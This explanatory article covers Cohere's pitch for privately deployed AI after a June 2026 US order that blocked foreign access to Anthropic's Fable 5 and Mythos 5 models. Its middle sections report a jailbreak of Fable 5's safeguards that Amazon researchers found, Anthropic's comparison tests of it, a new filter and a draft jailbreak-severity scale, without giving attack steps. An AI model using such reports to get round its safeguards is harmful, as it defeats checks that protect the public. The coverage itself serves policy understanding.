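# Cohere and the June 2026 US order against Anthropic's models

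## What Cohere said in June 2026, and the background to it

Cohere is a Canadian AI company that sells language models, and software built on them, to businesses and governments. On Monday 15 June 2026 its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, told the programme Bloomberg Tech that the company was receiving a "huge number of inbounds". On 12 June the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic, an American competitor, to bar all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. The US government lifted the order 18 days later. In the meantime Cohere's executives had used it to support their existing argument that customers who run Cohere's models on their own machines cannot lose them overnight, as they could a rented American model.

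Riehl (2026), in *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*, reported that Pineau had heard from business customers who wanted to widen the range of technology they could rely on. They asked about core models, meaning the language models themselves, and about an "orchestration and governance platform", which is software for running AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks) and controlling what those agents may do. Pineau also described many enquiries from governments, above all outside the US and China, that worried about their own access to the technology. Even investors asked for advice.

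An inbound is a sales enquiry that the possible customer starts. It may be a one-line email or the start of a large purchase, but it is not a contract or revenue. In Riehl's account, Pineau gave no figure, named no customer and made no comparison with an ordinary week. Anthropic had received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on the Friday, so a weekend and at most one working day had passed when she spoke. That is too little time for a ministry or bank to choose a supplier, but enough for worried people to send emails. There is little reason to doubt that they did, since Augure, another AI company in Toronto, also reported a jump in enquiries.

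Pineau repeated the claim a few days later to the German business newspaper Handelsblatt. According to osna.fm's *Anthropic US Restrictions Propel Global Demand for Non-American AI Competitors*, she said that the phone had been ringing constantly and that Cohere's "pipeline" of potential sales was full. She added that she hoped investors would now spread their money more widely, which would let Cohere train larger models. Cohere had a motive to describe demand favorably because it was seeking capital. Fortune (2026) had reported in April that a new funding round was coming.

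### Cohere before the order

Aidan Gomez, now the chief executive, and Nick Frosst were among the founders of Cohere, which started in Toronto in 2019. Gomez had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. *Cohere at $150M ARR* (Asplund) says the company began by selling outside developers access to its models over the internet, and changed course after OpenAI's ChatGPT had won over consumers and Anthropic's Claude had won over developers. Cohere turned to banks, hospitals, governments and defence bodies, which often cannot send sensitive data through another organisation's computers. Asplund dates this change to 2023. *AI firm Cohere doubles annualized revenue to $100 million on enterprise focus* (Wang, 2025) places the decisive shift in the third quarter of 2024, and reports that Gomez wrote a year-end memo giving models tailored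 to business users priority over ever larger general ones.

Cohere has two main product lines and does not sell to consumers. Command is a family of language models. North is a platform that office workers use to summarise documents and companies use to build AI agents. Royal Bank of Canada and the Korean group LG began testing North in January 2025. By the time Cohere made it generally available that August, The Logic reported, the company had already sold customised versions to Royal Bank, the telecom company Bell and the Saudi telecom company STC. Pineau joined Cohere the same month, after nearly eight years leading Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory.

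The usual measure of Cohere's size is annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions and contracts in force on a given date. A customer who signs in December for $12 million a year adds $12 million to ARR at once, although it may have paid only $1 million by New Year. Cohere told investors in February 2026 that its ARR had reached $240 million in 2025, against a target of $200 million. BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR* noted that the figure came from a memo CNBC obtained and that Cohere declined to comment on it. ARR had been about $100 million in May 2025 and $150 million in October. It therefore more than doubled in about seven months, before the US order, and any growth after June 2026 has to be compared with that pace. Cohere was still small compared with its American rivals. Asplund put Anthropic's annualised revenue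 at $5 billion as early as July 2025.

About 85% of Cohere's business in May 2025 came from private deployments, in which the customer runs the model on hardware or in a closed cloud area it controls. Most of the revenue came from long-term contracts. According to BetaKit's *Aidan Gomez says Cohere could IPO “soon” as company holds secondary sale*, the United States accounted for 80% of revenue in 2024, and Gomez said in October 2025 that most revenue now came from other countries. Asplund, however, estimated that the US share was still roughly 55% at about that time.

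In June, Cohere's sales pitch appealed to a fear that predated the order. A month earlier, Pineau had told AFP, in *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult*, that some customers in Europe and Asia were "afraid of just getting locked out" of American technology. Cohere had by then agreed to acquire the German firm Aleph Alpha, partly to reach such customers. Frosst made the same case in the BetaKit podcast *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?*, which he recorded before the order and BetaKit released after it. He said that technology from a single country that occasionally shuts off access is "not a foundation you can build on".

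### Anthropic's two models and the order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude family of models, released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to the partners in its Project Glasswing, a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. The two share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems check each request. If they detect one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 ran without the cybersecurity safeguards. Both models cost $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $50 per million output tokens.

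The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government issued it because of a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it closed both models to Americans as well.

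Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company's other models remained available. Customers abroad therefore lost only a model that had been on sale for three days, and few of them can have come to depend on it. The precedent probably alarmed them more than the outage. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that countries need "redundancy" and "diversification" in the models they use for security and critical systems. *U.S. controls on Anthropic show need for AI alternatives, not reliance* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported Carney's remarks alongside Gomez's description of the order as a "massive wake-up call".

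The main dates, several of them from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), are these:

- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Cohere publishes a small programming model, North Mini Code.
- 12 June: the Commerce Department issues the order, and Anthropic disables both models for all customers.
- 15 June: Pineau tells Bloomberg of a "huge number of inbounds".
- 23 June: Fortune publishes an interview in which Gomez calls renting AI a national security risk.
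- 26 June: the US government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- 30 June: the US government lifts the export controls on both models.
- 1 July: Fable 5 becomes available again to users worldwide.

### Who can switch a model off

A trained language model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers fixed during training. Anyone with suitable hardware and a copy of the weights can run the model, while users without a copy depend on someone who has one.

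An insurance company might want a model to summarise claims. With hosted access, its software sends the text of each claim through an interface called an API to the supplier's computers, which run the model and return a summary. The insurer needs no special hardware and can start within minutes, but it never holds the model's weights, so it can't get more summaries if the supplier closes its account. Fable 5 worked this way. Anthropic also offered it through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and customers who used those services lost access too. The supplier also handles the customer's data. Anthropic required all Fable 5 traffic to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse.

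Under private deployment, the insurer supplies the computers and Cohere supplies the model. After the contract is signed, Cohere sends the components, which typically take less than a day to install, according to Cohere's *Private deployments*. The components are the model, the software that feeds requests to it, and tools for adapting it to the insurer's data. The insurer's claims then go no further than its data centre. The insurer can also cut the computers off from all outside networks, which engineers call an air gap. Gomez told Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, that Cohere has no remote access to such systems and cannot revoke service on them.

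This is a strong technical protection, but it has limits. The insurer still relies on Cohere for new versions and technical help, and it uses the model under a commercial agreement. Cohere could stop providing updates even though it cannot shut down the model. Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* also counts a model as private if it runs in a virtual private cloud, a closed area that the customer rents from a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle. The insurer then controls the software, but another company owns the building and the chips and could in principle shut them down.

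The insurer needs no contract with the developer if it uses an open-weight model. Cohere released one, Command A+, on 20 May 2026. It has 218 billion weights, of which it uses 25 billion at a time, and Cohere (2026) presented it as a model for "sovereign critical infrastructure". Sovereign AI here means AI that a country or organisation can keep using without another state's permission, although definitions differ on what that requires. The insurer downloads the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and runs them on its own servers. The licence, Apache 2.0, permits commercial use and is irrevocable. If Cohere took the files down, the insurer's copy would still work. However, the insurer must find the hardware and engineers itself.

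Cohere also sells hosted access, and its *Deployment Options* describes the company's own hosted platform as the most common way to reach its models. This is compatible with the 85% share of private deployments if many hosted users spend little while a few large institutions pay for private installations. Cohere offers one model, North Mini Code, both through its API and as a free download, so it could cut off an API customer without affecting someone who had already downloaded a copy. Protection against a sudden shutdown therefore depends first on how a customer gets a model, and only then on the nationality of the company that made it.

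### The points in dispute

Cohere's claim to be the answer to the June order depends on three questions of fact. The first is whether enquiries became contracts and revenue beyond the growth Cohere already had. The second is whether its models could do the work for which customers wanted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune wrote in April that Cohere had struggled to keep pace with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a model that nobody can switch off is still a poor substitute if it cannot do that work. The third is whether Cohere itself is beyond the US government's reach. Its headquarters are in Toronto, but it has offices in San Francisco and New York, its investors include the American chipmaker Nvidia, and it offers its models through American cloud providers.

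## The US order and the dispute over whether it was justified

The June order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It required the company to get a government licence before giving any foreigner, anywhere, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The US government had never used export law to control access to an AI model, and several lawyers who studied the letter doubted that the law gave it that power.

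### From the launch to the letter

In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic worked with US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and outside testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the planned 9 June release and that nobody objected. The administration has not given its own account of these contacts.

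Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, raised the concern. Its researchers tested Fable 5 in the model's first days on sale and found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model's safeguards fail to stop them, which they reported to Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, traced how the finding reached the government. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Anthropic's Mythos models because of the danger that AI-assisted attacks posed to banks. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies. Axios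 reported that at least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

Accounts of that Friday differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that on a 1 pm call, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they did not explain. Both sources are unnamed and have a stake in the dispute. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

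News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quoted the letter's central sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement applied until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States. The term therefore covered a Canadian bank and an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco on a temporary work visa, but not a German with permanent residence in the United States. Anthropic's own summary of the order, however, referred to "any foreign national".

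American users lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. Checking passports at sign-up would not have been enough, since many requests do not come from someone logged in to Anthropic's website. For example, a contractor in Toronto may use an American insurer's claims software that has Fable 5 built in, without ever opening an Anthropic account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies about this kind of indirect use, through internal tools, AI agents and systems that pass requests on automatically. Anthropic would have needed to know who was behind each request, and would have faced criminal penalties if it guessed wrong. It could have applied for licences, but individual applications are impractical for a product that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people.

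Some organisations in Project Glasswing could keep using Mythos Preview, an earlier version from April that the order did not cover, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*.

### The legal mechanism

An export licence is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which civilian goods, software and technical information with possible military uses need one. It gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and sets out its detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally publishes its controls, but it can also impose a licence requirement on a single company at once by writing to it privately. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and Lutnick used one against Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations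 Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The rules also apply to people who never leave the United States. If an American engine maker shows controlled technical drawings to an Indian engineer in its Ohio office, the law treats this as an export to India (a "deemed export"), and the company needs the same licence as it would to send the drawings there. This is how an export order could apply to Anthropic's own staff.

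Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The first, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The second allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. That risk may well have been real for a model that could find and exploit software flaws. But Lutnick applied the requirement to every other country too, including Canada and Japan, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying it so broadly.

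It is also unclear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities: the model's weights, particular answers from the model, and access to it. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but Fable 5 customers never received them, so a control on weights alone would have affected some foreign employees and hardly any customers. Particular answers might count as technology if they helped someone develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That would justify restricting those answers, but a complete ban would need the further argument that Anthropic could not reliably filter them out. Lutnick's order covered access, meaning the ability to send a question and receive a reply, which has the weakest legal basis of the three.

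BIS itself had said, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown read the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power. This reading is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

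The government's best answer is that access allows distillation. A rival developer can send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the replies, acquiring some of the first model's abilities without obtaining its weights. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Access would then be a slow way of handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found this argument hard to reconcile with BIS's own rules, which exclude finished programs from deemed exports even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code, also slowly and imperfectly. BIS had also explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

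Rozenshtein called the legal authority for the order "plausible" on 15 June, before the text of the letter was public. Bloomberg published the text the next day, and lawyers who then analysed it were mostly more sceptical. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The case against the order was probably strongest on ordinary use over the internet, which mattered most to customers, but Anthropic complied and negotiated.

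Members of Congress also questioned the procedure. The 2018 Act describes an interagency process and public notice for identifying emerging technologies. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans wrote to Lutnick, asking whether he had followed this procedure and whether he had judged other companies' models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered them at a House hearing in July. He said there had been no interagency review and that an order issued by this kind of letter did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

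### The case for acting

The government bases much of its argument on what Anthropic has said about its own technology. In April the company restricted the first Mythos model to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It describes Mythos 5 as better at this than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If the safeguards on Fable 5 fail, anyone with an account may have a powerful hacking tool. Anthropic conceded at launch that no safeguard was perfect and that somebody would probably find a general way round them eventually.

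Then, two days after the launch, officials heard that the safeguards had failed in at least one way. The warning came from a company that stood to lose billions of dollars if Anthropic failed and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Nobody could know that week how widely the technique would work. Anthropic could restore a model taken offline by mistake, but a successful attack on a bank or a power grid would be irreversible. On this reasoning, the government was right to insist on a shutdown before an investigation.

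David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI czar, defended the order on similar grounds. In a post quoted by Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the administration had acted "reluctantly". He thought Anthropic was being inconsistent because it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon but dismissed a way to access those cyber abilities. Kessler later denied that Jassy's warning had decided the matter. He told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

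A second worry was who already had access to Mythos. Unauthorised outsiders had reached the restricted model in April. According to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarise, the administration approved a list of 111 organisations for access, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Other outlets identified the South Korean company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had promptly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

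This second worry explains parts of the order that the jailbreak does not. The order covered Mythos 5, whose users had no cybersecurity safeguards to get around. A ban on foreigners is also an odd remedy for a jailbreak that an American criminal could use just as well. The ban makes more sense if officials mainly feared that a foreign intelligence service would obtain the model, the risk Lutnick named in his letter. But the public evidence for that fear is thin. Semafor reported, citing an unnamed source, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic responded that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the Fable jailbreak.

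### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic objected first to the evidence. On 12 June it said that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally, and that the letter gave no details of their concern. As far as the company could tell, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which had turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses. Anthropic said that defenders make such requests every day, and that other public models would answer them without a jailbreak.

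Anthropic published fuller results on 30 June, after reviewing Amazon's report with the government and Amazon. Three less capable models found the same flaws as Fable 5: Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had not mentioned in its first statement that, in one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

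If a small model can produce the same demonstration, the demonstration does not show that Amazon had unlocked the special abilities of Mythos. That is a good answer to the claim that Fable 5 had become a cyberweapon, but a less complete answer to the worry that a persistent attacker could have taken the technique further, because comparing a handful of outputs cannot show what else the model might have produced. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, supported Anthropic's reading and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, but she had received the report from Anthropic.

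More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The evidence most awkward for the government is Anthropic's statement that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the safeguards Fable 5 had at launch and the improved ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. At the July hearing, Kessler said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department.

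Anthropic also objected to the standard. No developer knows how to make a model that nobody can jailbreak, so a rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall would stop every company from releasing frontier models. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials were nevertheless demanding guardrails that could not be bypassed. The company did not deny that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay that month, with outside assessment of the risks and protection against political favouritism. He wanted a process set out in law, and Anthropic said that a letter sent on a Friday afternoon without written evidence was not such a process.

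Given what officials knew on 12 June, a pause of a few days would have been fairly easy to defend. A worldwide licence requirement is harder to defend, and evidence that has come out since makes it look more disproportionate. The government may hold classified evidence about foreign access that would change this judgement.

### The quarrel before the order

Many people suspected the order had another motive, because Anthropic and the administration had been fighting for months. In October 2025 Sacks had accused the company of using fear to win regulation that would suit it. The Defense Department later sought a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models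 and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using the models in Pentagon work. No American company had received that label before. Anthropic was still contesting it in court when the June order arrived.

Sacks wrote that the order had nothing to do with any of this. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, undermined him by celebrating and writing that "every passing day" showed why the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Still, retaliation alone does not convincingly explain the order. The same administration had approved the list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the National Security Agency to use Mythos in its own operations. Hostility probably made officials less patient on 12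 June and less persuaded by Anthropic's assurances.

### How the order ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. Over the following days, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role that helped reduce friction, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz (2026) for *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

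The first concession came on 26 June, when Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, the more dangerous model. The exemption covered organisations on a list attached to his letter, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counted more than 100 US companies and government agencies on the list. Fable 5 remained restricted despite its stronger safeguards, which is understandable because anybody could sign up for it, whereas Mythos 5 went to named organisations that the government had approved. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

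On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing commitments Anthropic had made in return (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The company agreed to look for security risks and report them, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

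Anthropic gave more detail about its promises, saying that when a new model significantly advances abilities that matter to national security, designated government partners will get early access to the model and its safeguards so they can test both before a broad release. The company will also tell officials about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry-wide standard. It also trained a new filter for Fable 5 that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but the filter causes more of programmers' harmless requests to be refused.

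Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale is based on how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, since cheaper models could already do the same thing.

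None of these measures involved checking anyone's nationality. The order had barred foreigners, but on 1 July they could use Fable 5 again on the same terms as Americans. Commerce had either become convinced that the safeguards would work or decided that the ban did more harm than good. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* could not establish what had changed to address the department's concerns about foreign access.

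Mythos 5 returned more slowly outside the United States. In early June, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and the European Union had been offered access but lost it days later. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over the remaining partners, American and foreign, even though the law no longer required a licence for any of them. Foreign organisations were therefore waiting on an informal understanding between Anthropic and Washington. Anthropic had never planned to offer Mythos broadly. When it released version 5.1 of both models in September, it again sold Fable to everyone and kept Mythos for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

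### The customer who sued

Legion LegalTech, a small company in San Jose that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June and asked the federal court in Washington to annul the order. It employed developers in Canada and had lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. In its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion said Anthropic had cut it off only "under threat of enforcement consequences".

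Legion argued that Commerce had gone beyond the 2018 Act and that no existing export category covered access to a model hosted in the cloud. It also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials, which a separate law on economic sanctions protects from government control. Legion described Fable 5 as "integral" to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). TechSpot reported Legion's claim that each day without the model eroded the company's ability to survive. That claim is hard to take at face value because Legion had used the model for three days, but its argument about Commerce's powers did not depend on it.

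Legion dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The court therefore never ruled on Commerce's claim that using a model over the internet can be an export.

### OpenAI and the later accord

Before the shutdown ended, two White House offices made a similar but milder demand of OpenAI, asking it to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that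 this was not the company's preferred long-term approach, and OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

CAISI carried out further tests, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Axios reported that the administration had given it a green light. A White House official objected to the phrase in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official pointed to President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary testing before release and ruled out mandatory licensing. The order's text supported the official, but ten days after Trump signed it, Lutnick had imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic, and OpenAI had seen this happen. When a congressman asked Kessler in July what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the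 dissemination of the models".

OpenAI's case weakens the idea that the administration only wanted to punish Anthropic. It also meant that a foreign customer who lost Fable 5 in June could not simply switch to OpenAI's newest model, because the administration was influencing access to that model too. The two companies were still treated unequally. OpenAI had been showing its model to officials for about a month and could plan a limited launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product people were already using.

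On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord on what the White House calls "Super Intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves". The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, so it did not remove whatever power Commerce had to send another letter like the one of 12 June.

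## Cohere's case for a supplier outside the United States

The September accord left the Commerce Department free to send another letter, so customers abroad still have to plan for one. Cohere had begun making the case for a supplier outside the United States within days of the June order. Aidan Gomez, its chief executive, presented it to G7 leaders at their summit in Evian, then repeated it in an article for Fortune on 17 June, to the news agency AFP at the Vivatech trade fair in Paris on 18 June, at a conference in Rome on 19 June, and in a Fortune interview published on 23 June.

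He reasoned that a foreign government can take away a rented model overnight, and that a bank, hospital or army cannot risk losing a model it depends on. He concluded that such customers should hold the model themselves. Because most countries cannot afford to develop one, he argued that democracies should together support a few companies that can, including Cohere.

### The danger of renting

Gomez (2026) wrote in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice* that anyone who rents AI gives up control over their data, their security rules and their access to the model. He compared this to relying on a single source of energy or critical minerals. In his account, a company that changes its policy can cut a customer off just as a government's export order can. He told AFP that the shutdown was like everyone having "cold water splashed on their face", according to eNCA's *Europe risks 'total irrelevance'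 without sovereign tech* (2026). Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, was more restrained, telling Bloomberg that customers wanted control over a predictable set of technology and that the recall had introduced volatility, Riehl reported.

The June order proved that such a cut-off can happen. It is much weaker evidence of how often cut-offs will happen, because the US government had never done this before, lifted the order after 18 days and did not apply it to Anthropic's older models.

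Customers can also lose access to models from a supplier outside the United States. Cohere's agreement for hosted access allows it to suspend or revoke a customer's access at any time and for any reason, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. Microsoft and Oracle also offer Cohere models on their clouds, according to Cohere's documentation, and a German bank that used one of those services would still depend on an American company.

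### What an outage costs

In Rome, Gomez said that before countries install AI in water treatment plants, financial institutions and hospitals, they should make sure no foreign government can switch it off, according to *Reimagining Sovereign AI with Aidan Gomez* (2026). In a September essay for Cohere, he wrote that the company's systems already run inside banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries, where a failure can harm far more people than the individual user.

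Cohere's models were less capable than the best American ones, so this favours Cohere only if these customers would lose more from losing access to a model than from using a somewhat weaker one. Suppose a bank's staff would save 1,000 hours of work a day with a rented frontier model, and 900 with a weaker model on the bank's own computers. Over 250 working days, the rented model would save 25,000 more hours if it were always available. The shutdown lasted 12 working days, so a repeat would lose the bank 12,000 hours of savings. On these invented figures, the bank should rent even if it expected such an outage every year.

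The answer changes if the bank has built the model into the system that approves payments, because an outage could then stop people from receiving their wages. Gomez's argument is convincing for systems like this if the customer has no older model or manual procedure to fall back on, but it is weak for ordinary office work. Customers may even be safer with the US model in cyber defence, the main use of Mythos 5, because a weaker model can miss flaws that an attacker with a stronger one will find.

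A bank could also rent the best available model and keep a private one in reserve. That would protect it against an outage with little loss of quality, but Cohere would be selling a backup, which is a smaller business than replacing the American model.

### What a private customer receives

Cohere's remedy is private deployment, in which the customer runs the model itself. According to Cohere's *Private Deployment*, a customer that signs up receives a licence key and a list of the containers it may download. A container packages a program with the other files it needs to run. The customer's engineers use the key to download the containers, including the model's weights, from an online store. Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments* explains that they can then copy these files onto computers with no outside connection. After that, the model can answer questions without contacting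 Cohere.

The insurer does not need a large data centre, since Cohere says Command A+ can run on as few as two Nvidia H100 chips. Cohere also says its engineers help plan the installation and tune the model to the insurer's work. If the insurer also orders North, the platform for office workers and AI agents, it receives a copy of North and of the programs North relies on. These are Command, which writes the answers, and Embed, Rerank and Compass, which are used to search the insurer's documents.

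Gomez's claim that Cohere cannot revoke service on disconnected systems is largely correct. However, Cohere's licence lets it build in measures to prevent unauthorised use. These could include an expiry date hidden in the software, which would work without a connection. Cohere's installation guides do not mention one, but a cautious buyer would want the contract to prohibit it.

### What the licence lets Cohere do

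Cohere gives up the ability to switch off a customer's model but keeps many legal rights. The 20 July 2026 version of Cohere's Client License Agreement covers customers who buy through a partner company. Large customers that deal directly with Cohere may have negotiated better terms.

Under this agreement, the customer's licence is revocable and lasts only as long as its subscription. If the insurer's subscription ended on 31 December, it would have to stop using the model at once and delete it by 5 January. Cohere can also end the agreement if the customer breaks an important term and does not fix the problem within 14 days. It can send auditors at ten days' notice and change the agreement by posting new terms on its website.

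The agreement says that Cohere "may" provide updates, but does not promise any. The partner provides technical support, but can refuse it for a version more than two updates old. An insurer could therefore stay on a version it had tested, but might eventually lose support. Customers must also obey any US export laws that apply to them, and Cohere can end their access if it reasonably decides that their use may break those laws. The US government might therefore be able to restrict access through export laws.

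Another clause lets Cohere transfer the agreement to any other company without the customer's consent, which matters especially to customers who chose Cohere because it is Canadian. If an American company bought Cohere's business, a German ministry could end up with an American supplier. Canada tried to reduce this risk in October by taking a stake in Cohere that came with a promise to stay Canadian (Potter, 2026, *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*).

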